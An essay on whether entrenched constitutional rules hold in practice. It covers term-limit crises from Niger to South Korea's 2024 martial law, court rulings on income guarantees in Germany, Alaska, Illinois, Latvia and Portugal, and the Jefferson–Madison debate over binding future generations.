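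Tandja's success lasted six months after the referendum. Unions and opposition parties protested, West African governments suspended Niger from their regional bloc, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. In February 2010 soldiers overthrew him. They oversaw a new constitution that restored the two-term limit and again made it unamendable. The next elected president, Mahamadou Issoufou, served his two terms and left in 2021, so the restored rule held once. But the army deposed his successor in 2023, though he had not been trying to overstay, which shows that an army able to enforce a constitution against a president can also abolish it.

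### Crowds in Burkina Faso and votes in Malawi

Blaise Compaoré took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in 1987. The 1991 constitution allowed two seven-year terms, but his supporters removed the limit in 1997. A new limit of two five-year terms followed in 2000. Compaoré argued successfully that his earlier years did not count towards it, so he ran again in 2005 and 2010. He then had to leave office by 2015, but in 2014 he asked parliament to amend the constitution again.

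Compaoré seemed to have enough votes to pass the amendment without a referendum. But several of his prominent allies had left him that January and formed an opposition party. Tens of thousands of people came out to protest, and on 30 October, the day parliament was to vote, a crowd burned down the parliament building. Compaoré withdrew the amendment. The army then forced him to resign because, according to Versteeg and colleagues, it could see that opinion had turned against him.

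People in Burkina Faso had let Blaise Compaoré reset the term limit twice before, so the text alone had not moved them to resist. By 2014 they had lived under him for 27 years. As in Paraguay, the scheduled vote also helped them to organise. Elections followed in 2015, though the army took power again in 2022.

Malawi's parliament stopped President Bakili Muluzi from abolishing the two-term limit on the presidency. When he proposed the change in 2002, he bribed politicians, banned some public meetings and had his party's youth militia intimidate opponents. The bill still fell three votes short of the required two thirds. Eight members of his own party, who had campaigned against it, voted no. A second bill, for just one extra term, went to a committee and never came out. By then churches, donor governments and businessmen hoping for contracts from a new president had joined the opposition.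 The supermajority rule mattered a great deal, because Muluzi had won over a majority by bribery and threats but could not reach two thirds.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. It requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members, at least 151, demands it.

President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the Assembly, declared martial law on television at 10:28 pm on 3 December 2024. According to a timeline on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. At 11:25 pm the army chief became martial law commander and issued a decree banning all political activity. More than 200 soldiers entered the Assembly grounds around midnight.

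Staff barricaded the doors with furniture while citizens outside stood in the way of soldiers and vehicles. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, who had climbed a fence, insisted on following the correct procedure before he opened the vote. At about one in the morning, the members present voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former South Korean President Yoon sentenced to life in prison*. Some belonged to Yoon's own party. The troops withdrew, and the cabinet ended martial law before dawn.

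Kwak Nohyun, a former law professor, credits the citizens, the lawmakers who scaled the walls, the votes from Yoon's party and the half-hearted conduct of the troops (Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*). Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded one of the units, later testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out. He told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. His refusal fits Dragu and Polborn's model, in which each official hesitates because others seem likely to hesitate too.

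The vote was closer than it looks, because if the police had also kept out 40 of the 190 members who voted, the Assembly would have been one vote short. The court that later tried Yoon observed that his plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. A better-prepared president might have prevented the vote.

Removing Yoon took four more months. An impeachment motion needed two thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes, and the first failed because Yoon's party boycotted it. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* notes that the second passed with 204 votes on 14 December, after large protests. The case then went to the Constitutional Court, where at least six judges had to agree to remove him. Three of its nine seats were empty, so a single dissenting judge could have kept Yoon in office. The acting president,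 Han Duck-soo, declined to appoint the three judges the Assembly had chosen, a tactic similar to President Duda's in Poland. The Assembly also impeached Han, and his replacement appointed two of the three.

On 4 April 2025 the Court voted eight to none to remove Yoon. The judges whom Yoon or his party had appointed voted with the rest, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. Voters elected Yoon's rival Lee Jae Myung president that June.

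Some of those around Yoon did go along with him. In January 2025 his security service blocked investigators who came to arrest him. The Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July 2026 for this and for denying cabinet members their right to discuss martial law beforehand. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon had called in 11 cabinet members shortly before the broadcast, and that several of them said he had merely informed them of his decision. Nine others were notified too late or not at all.

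In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. He had argued that the Assembly's repeated impeachments and budget cuts had made governing impossible, and that the constitution gave him the power to declare martial law. The judges answered that he had attacked the constitution by using that power to stop the Assembly from working. They held that a president can commit insurrection even if the disorder is short and causes little bloodshed. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the court also convicted the former defence minister and several police and intelligence chiefs. It acquitted two other officers because prosecutors had not proved that they shared the plan's purpose.

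That judgment is not final. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. The verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the same court cut another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23, in a case about drones he sent over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). In November the Supreme Court also reopened Han's conviction by sending his case back for a new decision, although it agreed that pressing ministers to sign the decree amounted to taking part in the insurrection (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial*, 2026).

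In the earlier compliance condition, these sentences increase L, which here is what a future president would lose if a similar attempt failed.

### Birthright citizenship in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, grants citizenship to everyone born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In 1898 the Supreme Court applied it to the son of Chinese parents who could not become citizens themselves. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump adopted a narrower reading in an executive order directing federal agencies to deny citizenship papers, passports and Social Security numbers to newborns if neither parent was a citizen or permanent resident. The administration argued that the amendment did not cover families without a permanent home in the country or "allegiance" to it, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Trump’s Birthright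 Citizenship Order* (2026).

More than 20 states and several civil rights groups sued within days. John Coughenour, a federal judge in Seattle whom Ronald Reagan had appointed, blocked the order on 23 January and called it blatantly unconstitutional. Other judges also blocked it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that judges had generally gone too far in blocking policies for the whole country, but it did not decide whether the order was lawful. The challengers then brought a class action. In July a judge in New Hampshire protected every child the order would have affected, and the order never took effect.

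On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's birthright citizenship order by six votes to three. The majority held that the Constitution gives citizenship to "every free-born person in this land" (Roll Call, *Supreme Court ends Trump’s birthright citizenship change*, 2026). Only five of the six justices relied on the Constitution. The sixth, Brett Kavanaugh, relied on a federal statute (Samson, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship order*, 2026). Congress can change a statute by a simple majority, so the entrenched rule itself survived by one vote.

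Obeying the courts on this question required little of the administration, because officials only had to keep issuing the same papers. Orders to bring people back or release them demand more, and the administration's record on those was worse. In March 2025 a judge in Washington ordered the administration to turn around planes taking Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, but they did not turn back. The judge later found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, and appeals then delayed the case. In April 2025 the Supreme Court told the government to help bring back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had sent to El Salvador by mistake. He returned in June to face criminal charges.

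In July 2025, The Washington Post found 165 lawsuits in which courts had ruled against the administration. In 57 of them, about a third, someone had accused officials of defying or frustrating the court. Lawyers have reasons to make such accusations, which are weaker evidence than a judge's findings, but judges have also found violations. In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases, most of which involved people in detention.

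The administration did not claim a right to ignore the Supreme Court in any of these disputes. It mostly disobeyed lower courts, and mostly through delay, neglect and narrow readings of their orders. A detained migrant has far less help than the parents of the affected newborns, who had 20 states behind them. On this evidence, a written limit can hold in a famous case while officials break orders in hundreds of obscure ones.

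### Comparing the cases

The table compares the six main cases.

| Case | Clarity of the violation | Organised opposition | Security forces | Election still to come | Outside pressure | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1975–77 | low: the government used emergency powers and amendments | strong, but its leaders were in jail | obeyed the government | yes, though later than planned | some criticism | only after the 1977 election |
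| Colombia, 2010 | low: judges inferred the limit | moderate | played no part | yes, in three months | little | yes |
| Niger, 2009 | high: the text forbade any change | strong | obeyed for months, then staged a coup | yes, but the opposition boycotted it | strong | no, though soldiers later restored it |
| Burkina Faso, 2014 | moderate: a legal amendment, but a familiar trick | very strong, including former allies | turned on the president | yes, in 2015 | some | yes |
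| South Korea, 2024 | high | strong, inside and outside the Assembly | obeyed half-heartedly | yes, in 2027 | little | yes |
| United States, 2025–26 | high to most judges | strong, including states | played no part | yes, in November 2026 | little | yes on citizenship; partly on other court orders |

The cases of Niger and Colombia show that how clearly a limit is written does not predict whether it will hold. Clarity may have mattered more in Seoul, where lawmakers had two hours to act and knew exactly how many votes they needed to end martial law.

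Outside pressure was strongest in Niger, where Tandja resisted it until his own soldiers overthrew him. The pressure probably weakened him, since his government depended on aid, but we cannot separate its effect from that of the strikes and protests.

The behaviour of the security forces fits the outcomes better. Compaoré fell once the army would no longer protect him, and Yoon's plan failed partly because soldiers did not press it. India's police did what Gandhi asked, and her detentions went on until she lost an election. But this pattern is partly hindsight. If Korean troops had cleared the chamber at midnight, nobody would describe them as hesitant. Commanders also watch the crowd and the parliament before they choose a side, so their refusal to back a leader may be as much a result of the opposition's strength as a separate cause of its success.

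Six cases are too few to weigh five factors against each other. They are also unrepresentative, since they are well known largely because somebody resisted. They are better evidence of how a limit can hold than of how often limits do. Many more presidents have stayed past their limits with a compliant court and little protest in the capital, and courts have very rarely stopped such attempts.

In all of these cases, the executive still needed something from people who could refuse. Gandhi needed votes, Uribe needed a place on the ballot, and Muluzi needed three more members of parliament to support him. Compaoré and Yoon needed soldiers willing to use force against a crowd. Trump needed thousands of clerks to carry out his order by turning families away, but the courts barred them from starting.

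## Have entrenched guarantees of income held?

A government can weaken a guarantee of income by trimming the payment or by leaving it unchanged while prices rise, and either is much harder to notice than soldiers outside a parliament. These guarantees also cost money every year, so a government that runs short has a reason to break them even if it does not want to stay in power unlawfully. Courts in Germany, Alaska, Illinois, Latvia and Portugal have had to decide whether a constitution stopped the state from paying people less.

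### Germany's right to a minimum

Germany's Basic Law does not explicitly promise anyone money. Bittner notes in *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World* that its framers did not envisage a constitutional right to state benefits. On 9 February 2010, the Constitutional Court derived such a right from human dignity in Article 1 and the social state in Article 20, both of which the eternity clause protects. The Court held that the two articles together entitle everyone in need to the means for physical existence and for a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life.

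Parliament may not abolish this right, but it decides how much to pay. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book* (2010), judges ask only whether the amount itself is "evidently insufficient". They look more closely at how parliament calculated it. Parliament must use reliable figures and a method that it has disclosed and followed consistently.

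The benefit was the basic payment for people without work, which in 2005 came to €345 a month for a single adult in western Germany and €207 for a child under 14. The Court struck down both amounts because of how they had been calculated, though it did not find either evidently insufficient. Officials had started from what the poorest fifth of single households spent, leaving out those on social assistance, and then removed items they considered unnecessary. They made deductions for furs and gliders without checking whether these households bought any. They cut the figure for electricity by 15 percent without evidence and left out education. For children they simply took 60 percent of the adult rate, although children have needs that most adults don't, such as schoolbooks.

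The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until the end of 2010 to recalculate the rates. In the meantime, people with an unavoidable and recurring special need could claim extra money directly under the constitution. Parliament passed the new law about three months late and backdated it to January 2011. The rate for a single adult rose from €359 to €364, and poor children also gained help with school costs and activities. In 2014 the Court reviewed the later rates and let them stand, though it told parliament to watch particular costs such as electricity.

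The €5 rise was small for a landmark judgment, but it followed from the kind of right the Court had recognised. That right required a better calculation, which need not produce a much larger amount.

### How far the state may cut

Benefit cuts imposed as punishment were a harder test of the right. Before 2019, a claimant who refused a suitable job or training place lost 30 percent of the basic payment for three months. A second breach within a year raised the cut to 60 percent, and a third ended all payments, including those for rent and health insurance. The case that reached the Court involved a trained warehouse clerk who told an employer he would rather work in sales and later failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job.

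The Court accepted that the state may require people who can work to help themselves, and may cut benefits to make them do so. But it set strict conditions, because people still need food when they break a rule. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019), the longer a sanction has been in force, the less parliament may rely on assumptions. A cut of 30 percent was acceptable if officials could waive it in cases of extreme hardship and end it once the person cooperated. The Court rejected larger cuts because nobody had shown that they worked. It made one exception, allowing the state to stop benefits entirely while a person refuses, without good reason, a real job that would pay enough to live on.

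A 2023 reform made the sanctions milder. The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats tightened them again in a law that the Bundestag passed on 5 March 2026. Most of it took effect on 1 July. The table draws partly on the labour ministry's guide to the changes, *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (BMAS, 2026).

| Conduct | Before the 2019 ruling | After the 2023 reform | Since the 2026 reform |
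|---|---|---|---|
| First breach of duty | 30% for three months | 10% for one month | 30% for three months |
| Second breach | 60% for three months | 20% for two months | 30% for three months |
| Third breach | everything for three months | 30% for three months | 30% for three months |
| Missed appointments | 10% for each | 10% for each | nothing for the first, 30% for the second, everything after three in a row |
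| Refusing an actual job | same as other breaches | from 2024, the whole basic payment, but only after an earlier breach | the whole basic payment, with no earlier breach needed |

The flat 30 percent cut, which is €169 a month for a single adult on €563, stays within the limit the Court set in 2019. The rule on refusing a job closely follows the Court's exception, since it applies only when the person could start the job immediately and deliberately refuses it. The state also keeps paying the rent. The evidence for this sanction is weak, however. Tacheles (2025), a group that advises benefit claimants, objected that the government was keeping it without first carrying out the planned study of whether it worked.

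The rule on missed appointments is the most doubtful. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Dreizehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze* (2026), a person who misses three appointments in a row without good reason counts as unreachable. The basic payment then stops, and the payment for rent stops a month later. Missing appointments is not the same as turning down paid work, so the 2019 exception does not obviously apply.

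Green members of parliament asked the government how losing all benefits in this way fitted the constitution. It replied that this is an exclusion from benefits and not a reduction, because only people who can be reached are entitled to them (Bundesregierung's *Sicherung des Existenzminimums in der geplanten Grundsicherung* (2026)). The person concerned loses the same amount under either label. The government's other arguments were better. Job centres must consider hardship before they act, the threat of homelessness may count as hardship, and benefits resume on the day the person turns up. But when the members asked about somebody in a coma, the government said it assumed that the job centre would hear about it, perhaps from a third party.

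The Left Party said on 1 July that it was considering a constitutional challenge, according to *Linke prüft Verfassungsklage gegen neue Grundsicherung* (2026). It would need the support of 158 of the Bundestag's 630 members, but the Left and the Greens together won only 149 seats in 2025. A claimant could instead sue in a social court, which might refer the case to the Constitutional Court. The warehouse clerk's case took that route, and the ruling came about three years after the referral.

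Parliament has also saved money without changing any rule in the table. A single adult has received €563 since January 2024, and in November 2026 the Bundestag voted to keep the rates unchanged until mid-2028 (Klose 2026, *Grundsicherung*). If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the payment would by then buy about 8.5 percent less than in January 2024. The freeze partly corrects for the 12 percent increase in 2024, which exceeded inflation. The Court said in 2010 that parliament must update the benefit regularly, but a claimant challenging the freeze would have to show that the amount had become evidently insufficient or that the calculation was unsound.

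### Alaska's fund and Alaska's dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the money deposited in the state's Permanent Fund but does not mention the people who receive income from it. In 1976, the year before oil began to flow from Prudhoe Bay, voters approved an amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar revenue into the fund. The state may invest this principal but not spend it. The fund's earnings go into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

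The legislature used those earnings to create a yearly dividend for every resident. Alaskans received the first one, of $1,000, in 1982. An ordinary law later set the amount with a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. Many people thought the dividend was safe without constitutional protection, for the same reason Social Security is. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the earnings on government services, and 83 percent said no.

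Then the oil price fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to below $30 in early 2016. Alaska has no state income or sales tax, and its deficit reached several billion dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050, which cost a family of four about $4,100. Overriding the veto would have taken the votes of 45 of the 60 legislators, and the legislature did not attempt it.

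State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the earnings to dividends in advance, so that no yearly vote was needed and the governor had nothing to veto. In August 2017, in *Wielechowski v. State*, the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, and the judges held that the amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund but not for payments out of it. Legislators therefore have to weigh the dividend against schools and roads in each year's budget.

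A 2018 law limited how much the state could draw from the fund each year but did not set the share of the draw that must go to dividends. The legislature has not followed the old formula since.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent Fund, most of it protected principal | about $53 billion | more than $80 billion |
| Dividend under the formula | about $2,050 | about $3,800 |
| Dividend paid | $1,022 | $1,000 |

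Residents received half of the amount due under the formula in 2016 and about a quarter in 2025, though the fund grew by more than half between those years. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third of the first one ever paid.

Voters punished the cut to some extent. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and back payments. But Dunleavy could not get the legislature to deliver them. The dividend's popularity had protected it while oil revenue was high. Once revenue fell, keeping the dividend meant new taxes or deep cuts to services, which Alaskans also disliked.

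### Illinois pensions

The guarantee in Illinois is more precise. The state's 1970 constitution makes membership in a public pension system an enforceable contract, "the benefits of which shall not be diminished or impaired." By 2013 the state had promised about $100 billion more in pensions than it had put aside. The legislature passed a law raising the retirement age for younger workers and reducing the yearly increases for people already retired. A teacher with 30 years of service and a pension of $50,000 would have received a first increase of about $900 instead of $1,500.

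Retired employees and unions sued. The state argued that it could override the clause in an emergency. On 8 May 2015 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the whole law, writing that "crisis is not an excuse to abandon the rule of law." The judges pointed out that the legislature had caused much of the shortage by underpaying the pension funds for decades, and that it could have raised taxes.

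Illinois obeyed the pension clause, and others bore the cost. The state went two years without a full budget, during which universities and charities lost much of their state funding. In 2017 the legislature raised the income tax rate from 3.75 to 4.95 percent. Workers hired since 2011 already had much smaller pensions, which was lawful because the clause protects only existing members. The pension shortfall nevertheless grew to more than $140 billion by 2024. The clause protects the payments retirees receive, but courts had earlier ruled that it does not require the state to set money aside for them.

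Michigan's constitution has a similar clause, but it did not prevent cuts to the pensions of Detroit's retired city workers. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, a federal judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed the city to make the cuts. Most general retirees lost 4.5 percent of their pensions and all future increases for inflation. US states cannot declare bankruptcy, so Illinois could not cut its pensions this way.

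### Latvia and Portugal in the financial crisis

Latvia's economy shrank by about 14 percent in 2009, and the government relied on loans from the International Monetary Fund, the European Union and others. In June parliament cut old-age pensions by 10 percent, and by 70 percent for pensioners who still worked. Latvia's constitution guarantees a right to social security in old age but does not specify an amount.

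On 21 December 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down the cuts. It accepted that a state may reduce pensions in a crisis, but found that parliament had not properly considered gentler alternatives and that a promise to foreign lenders could not override a constitutional right. The state stopped the deductions and repaid what it had withheld. It also suspended regular pension increases until 2013, so inflation still reduced the real value of pensions.

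Portugal's parliament deleted a supposedly permanent constitutional clause on public ownership in 1989. When judges later defended incomes, they relied mainly on general principles such as equality. Portugal took a rescue loan from the EU and the IMF in 2011, and its 2012 budget withheld two extra months' pay from better-paid public employees and from pensioners on similar incomes. In July 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled that this violated equality because people with the same income in the private sector had not made the same sacrifice. It let the government keep the savings for 2012 because the year was half over.

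The government restored one of the two payments for public employees and sharply increased income tax for nearly everybody. In April 2013 the Court struck down the remaining cut to holiday pay and a levy on sickness and unemployment benefits, together worth about €1.3 billion. Prime Minister Pedro Passos Coelho announced he would make up the money by cutting health, education and social security instead. That December the Court rejected a cut of about 10 percent to public-sector pensions because it broke the trust of people who had planned their lives around those pensions. The government then extended a temporary levy to smaller pensions, and the Court accepted it in July 2014.

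### Rights that do not raise spending

These rulings seem to contradict Chilton and Versteeg's 2017 article *Rights without Resources*, which compared countries and found that constitutional rights to education and healthcare do not raise spending on either.

Both can be true, because a court can protect one group's money without changing total spending. Suppose a government that spends 1,000 must save 100 and plans to take 40 of that from pensions. If judges block the pension cut, the government may cut 40 from hospitals instead. Spending falls to 900 either way, so a study of total spending would find no effect, although pensioners are better off by 40. Passos Coelho responded in much this way in 2013.

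The German ruling of 2010 suggests another reason, which is that a right to a sound calculation may bring fairer treatment of schoolbooks and electricity but hardly any extra money. The selection of cases also matters. Lawyers remember Latvia and Illinois because the claimants won, but the comparison includes many countries where nobody ever enforced the right. The comparison covers schools and healthcare, not cash benefits, so it is only indirect evidence about a guaranteed income. Still, it is a good reason not to expect a constitutional promise to make a government provide resources it otherwise would not.

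### What separated the guarantees that held

| Guarantee | What the constitution fixed | Who could claim | Money set aside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German minimum | a principle | anyone in need | no | large sanctions limited, amount barely changed |
| Alaska's principal | the money itself | nobody individually | yes | intact and growing |
| Alaska's dividend | nothing | residents, under an ordinary law | only earnings the legislature could spend | halved, then cut further |
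| Illinois pensions | each member's benefit | existing members | less than half | paid in full |
| Latvian pensions | a principle | pensioners | no | restored, then frozen |
| Portuguese pay and pensions | general principles | public employees and pensioners | no | partly restored |

Setting money aside did less to protect people's income than one might expect. It protected the principal of Alaska's fund very well, but residents had no constitutional claim on the income. Illinois retirees had a constitutional claim to their pensions, and their income was much better protected even though the state had set aside too little money to pay them.

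Guarantees of a definite amount seem to have protected income better than vaguer rights. An Illinois judge could compare a retiree's pension under the old law with the new one and see that it was smaller. German judges have no such figure, so they defer to parliament unless the amount is plainly too low or the reasoning is poor. The vaguer right does have the advantage of covering people who become poor in the future, while the Illinois clause gave nothing extra to workers hired after 2011. A fixed amount also needs protection against inflation, or a government can let its real value fall.

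Pensioners also had more support than most groups. They are numerous, they vote, and many people expect to join them. In Illinois they had unions to pay for lawyers, which fits the evidence that rights fare better when organizations defend them. German claimants who miss appointments have few defenders, and parliament has cut their benefits most sharply. Alaska's dividend is harder to explain this way, since nearly every voter receives it, yet each resident lost about $1,000 in 2016. That loss was painful but less frightening than losing part of a pension.

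Alaska could combine a protected fund with a constitutional claim to a share of the fund's income. In 2021 Governor Dunleavy proposed an amendment that would have reserved half of each year's draw from the fund for dividends. It needed a two-thirds vote in each house before it could go to the voters, and the legislature did not pass it, partly because it would have left less money for schools and other services.

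## Should one generation bind later ones?

Governor Dunleavy's amendment would have committed Alaskans not yet born to paying the dividend, though most of them might prefer better schools. Even if such a promise held, would anyone have the right to make it?

### The earth belongs to the living

Jefferson thought one generation should not bind later ones. On 6 September 1789, while France was drafting a constitution, he wrote to Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take its produce without owning it. When a landowner dies, heirs and creditors get the land only because the law of their society gives it to them. No such law applies between generations, so Jefferson compared them to independent nations, which cannot leave their debts for one another to pay.

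To calculate how long a generation lasts, Jefferson used a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a country where 23,994 people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 inhabitants, including 348,417 adults over 21. Half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". The term would be longer today. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and births stayed constant, half of the adults would be dead after about 30 years.

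Jefferson thought that the power to repeal laws protected the living much less than letting laws expire would. Representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so a majority may want a law gone and still fail to remove it. Entrenchment deliberately creates the same difficulty. Under Article V of the US Constitution, 13 states can preserve a rule that the other 37 want to abolish, even if everyone who voted for it is dead.

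### Waldron on trusting other citizens

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to entrenchment on grounds that apply even within a single generation. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he argues that calling people right-bearers expresses some confidence in their moral capacities, including their ability to think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's. He finds it odd, then, to put those rights beyond their reach because they can't be trusted to argue about them. In a 1993 article, he described entrenchment as a mixture of self-assurance and mistrust, in which supporters are sure that their own view of a right is correct and equally sure that anyone who later wants to revise it will be wrong.

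Entrenching a provision does not end disagreement about it, because judges have to interpret the text and settle their own disagreements by vote. Germany's judges, for example, upheld secret wiretapping by five to three. Dorf (2009) raises a further problem for the view that constitutional rights protect against moral decline. Many values that Americans now cherish would have seemed decadent to the framers, so a generation that tries to prevent decay may be preventing improvement.

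Waldron (2006) applies the argument only to countries with working democratic institutions, working courts and a general commitment to rights, whose people disagree about what those rights require. Neither Germany in March 1933 nor India during the Emergency met these conditions. Hutchinson's *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review* (2009) explains that Waldron considers it unclear whether courts or legislatures reach better results and relies mainly on the fairness of letting citizens' representatives decide.

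Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, compares Waldron to Hobbes because both start from deep disagreement and look for a peaceful way to settle it. Eisgruber thinks Waldron underestimates how complicated self-government is. The history of the Cape franchise supports this objection. A majority vote depends on earlier rules about who sits in which house, and in 1955 the National Party used an ordinary majority to change those rules and get the result it wanted.

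### What Madison answered

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 to Jefferson's proposal that a constitution should lapse every 19 years. He called the idea a great one but doubted that it suited "the course of human affairs". He argued that such a constitution would never grow old enough to win people's respect, that each renewal would create new factions, and that the country might have no government at all if a renewal failed.

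Madison argued that a generation can fairly be bound by debts it inherits. Nature may give the earth to the living, but it does not give them the improvements that the dead made. People who use those improvements owe something in return, which they can give only by carrying out what the dead asked. A country may also borrow to fight off a conquest that would have harmed its descendants for generations. Madison's test was whether a generation charges its successors more than it has given them. By that test, people who inherited an automated economy might be obliged to honor whatever guarantee its builders had attached to it.

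Most property rights depend on ordinary laws. If those laws expired on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to renew the old laws would fight those who wanted new ones.

Madison's last argument was that people tacitly consent to established laws unless they object. Without that assumption, even majority rule would collapse, because people coming of age have never agreed to be bound by majorities, and each would have to give express consent.

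Tacit assent justifies ordinary laws better than entrenched ones. If 60 percent of voters want to repeal a clause and the constitution requires two thirds, the clause survives even though most voters have not assented to it. Madison himself hoped Jefferson's principle would be "a salutary curb" on generations that might burden their successors.

### Holmes and Elster on self-binding

In a 1988 essay, *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes argued that Jefferson's objection treats a constitution as only a set of restraints. But some rules make an activity possible, as the rules of grammar make speech possible. Until a country has rules about who votes, when, and how officials count the votes, it has no majority will to frustrate.

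Holmes also pointed out that one generation can protect a third from the second. A ban on cancelling elections limits what voters can do in 2030, but it means voters in 2050 will still have a choice. Jefferson's plan needed a rule of this kind. He wanted France's new constitution to forbid the nation from taking on debts lasting more than 19 years. By his own reasoning, that limit would also lapse after 19 years, just when a new generation might be tempted to borrow.

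This defence fits elections and free speech better than a pension formula, since later voters can choose freely under any pension formula. A guaranteed income falls in between. People who depend on an official's favour for food cannot easily vote against that official, which is a reason to entrench a minimum income but not any particular amount above it.

The social theorist Jon Elster came to doubt that constitutions are a form of self-binding. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he compared a society adopting a constitution to Ulysses tying himself to the mast, though he already noticed that each generation wants to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that people in politics try to bind only others, and Elster now thought this was closer to the truth.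 Fidesz, for example, wrote its two-thirds rules to bind later governments.

Waldron raised a different objection to the comparison with Ulysses. He imagined a woman who settles on a strict faith after long doubt, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. Ulysses was under a spell when he begged for release, but she is reconsidering, and a friend who refuses sides with her earlier judgement against her present one. The self-binding defence therefore works best for rules that people may want to break in a panic or for private gain, such as a ban on torture, and worst for questions on which they may have learned something.

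### When the protected rule is a wrong

At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, John Rutledge of South Carolina said he could never accept an amending power that let states without slaves alter the clauses on slavery. The delegates therefore made the clause protecting the slave trade unamendable until 1808. Madison objected that 20 more years of the trade would do all the harm anyone could fear. South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and ships landed roughly 40,000 enslaved Africans at Charleston over the next four years. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

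Early in 1861, after seven Southern states had left the Union, Congress tried to keep the others by proposing the Corwin Amendment. It would have permanently barred any amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery in a state. The House approved it by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly two thirds. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a promise "express, and irrevocable". Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless. In 1865 the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

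Slavery hardly needed the extra protection of the Corwin Amendment. Fifteen of the 34 states allowed slavery in early 1861, and nine were enough to block an amendment. Fifteen could block one even in today's union of 50. The ordinary three-quarters rule would have protected slavery for as long as those states wanted it, and it took a war to change that. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that the US Constitution requires only that people follow the right procedure, whether or not their choice is moral. On that view, Article V was equally open to the Corwin Amendment and to abolition. An eternity clause does restrict the content of amendments, but it reflects the moral views of its drafters, who may also be wrong, as Suteu's criticism of clauses about national identity suggests.

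### How long constitutions last

Constitutions have, on average, lasted nearly as long as Jefferson's limit, though not by design. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006 and estimated an average life of 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and 19 percent reached 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe but only 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median at 19 years, the same as Jefferson's figure.

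They also asked what helps a constitution survive. They estimated how likely each amendment procedure made an amendment in a given year, holding other conditions constant. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions that let courts review laws also lasted longer, probably because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it. *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law* (Hirschl 2010), a review of the book, also lists an inclusive drafting process and a detailed text as helpful.

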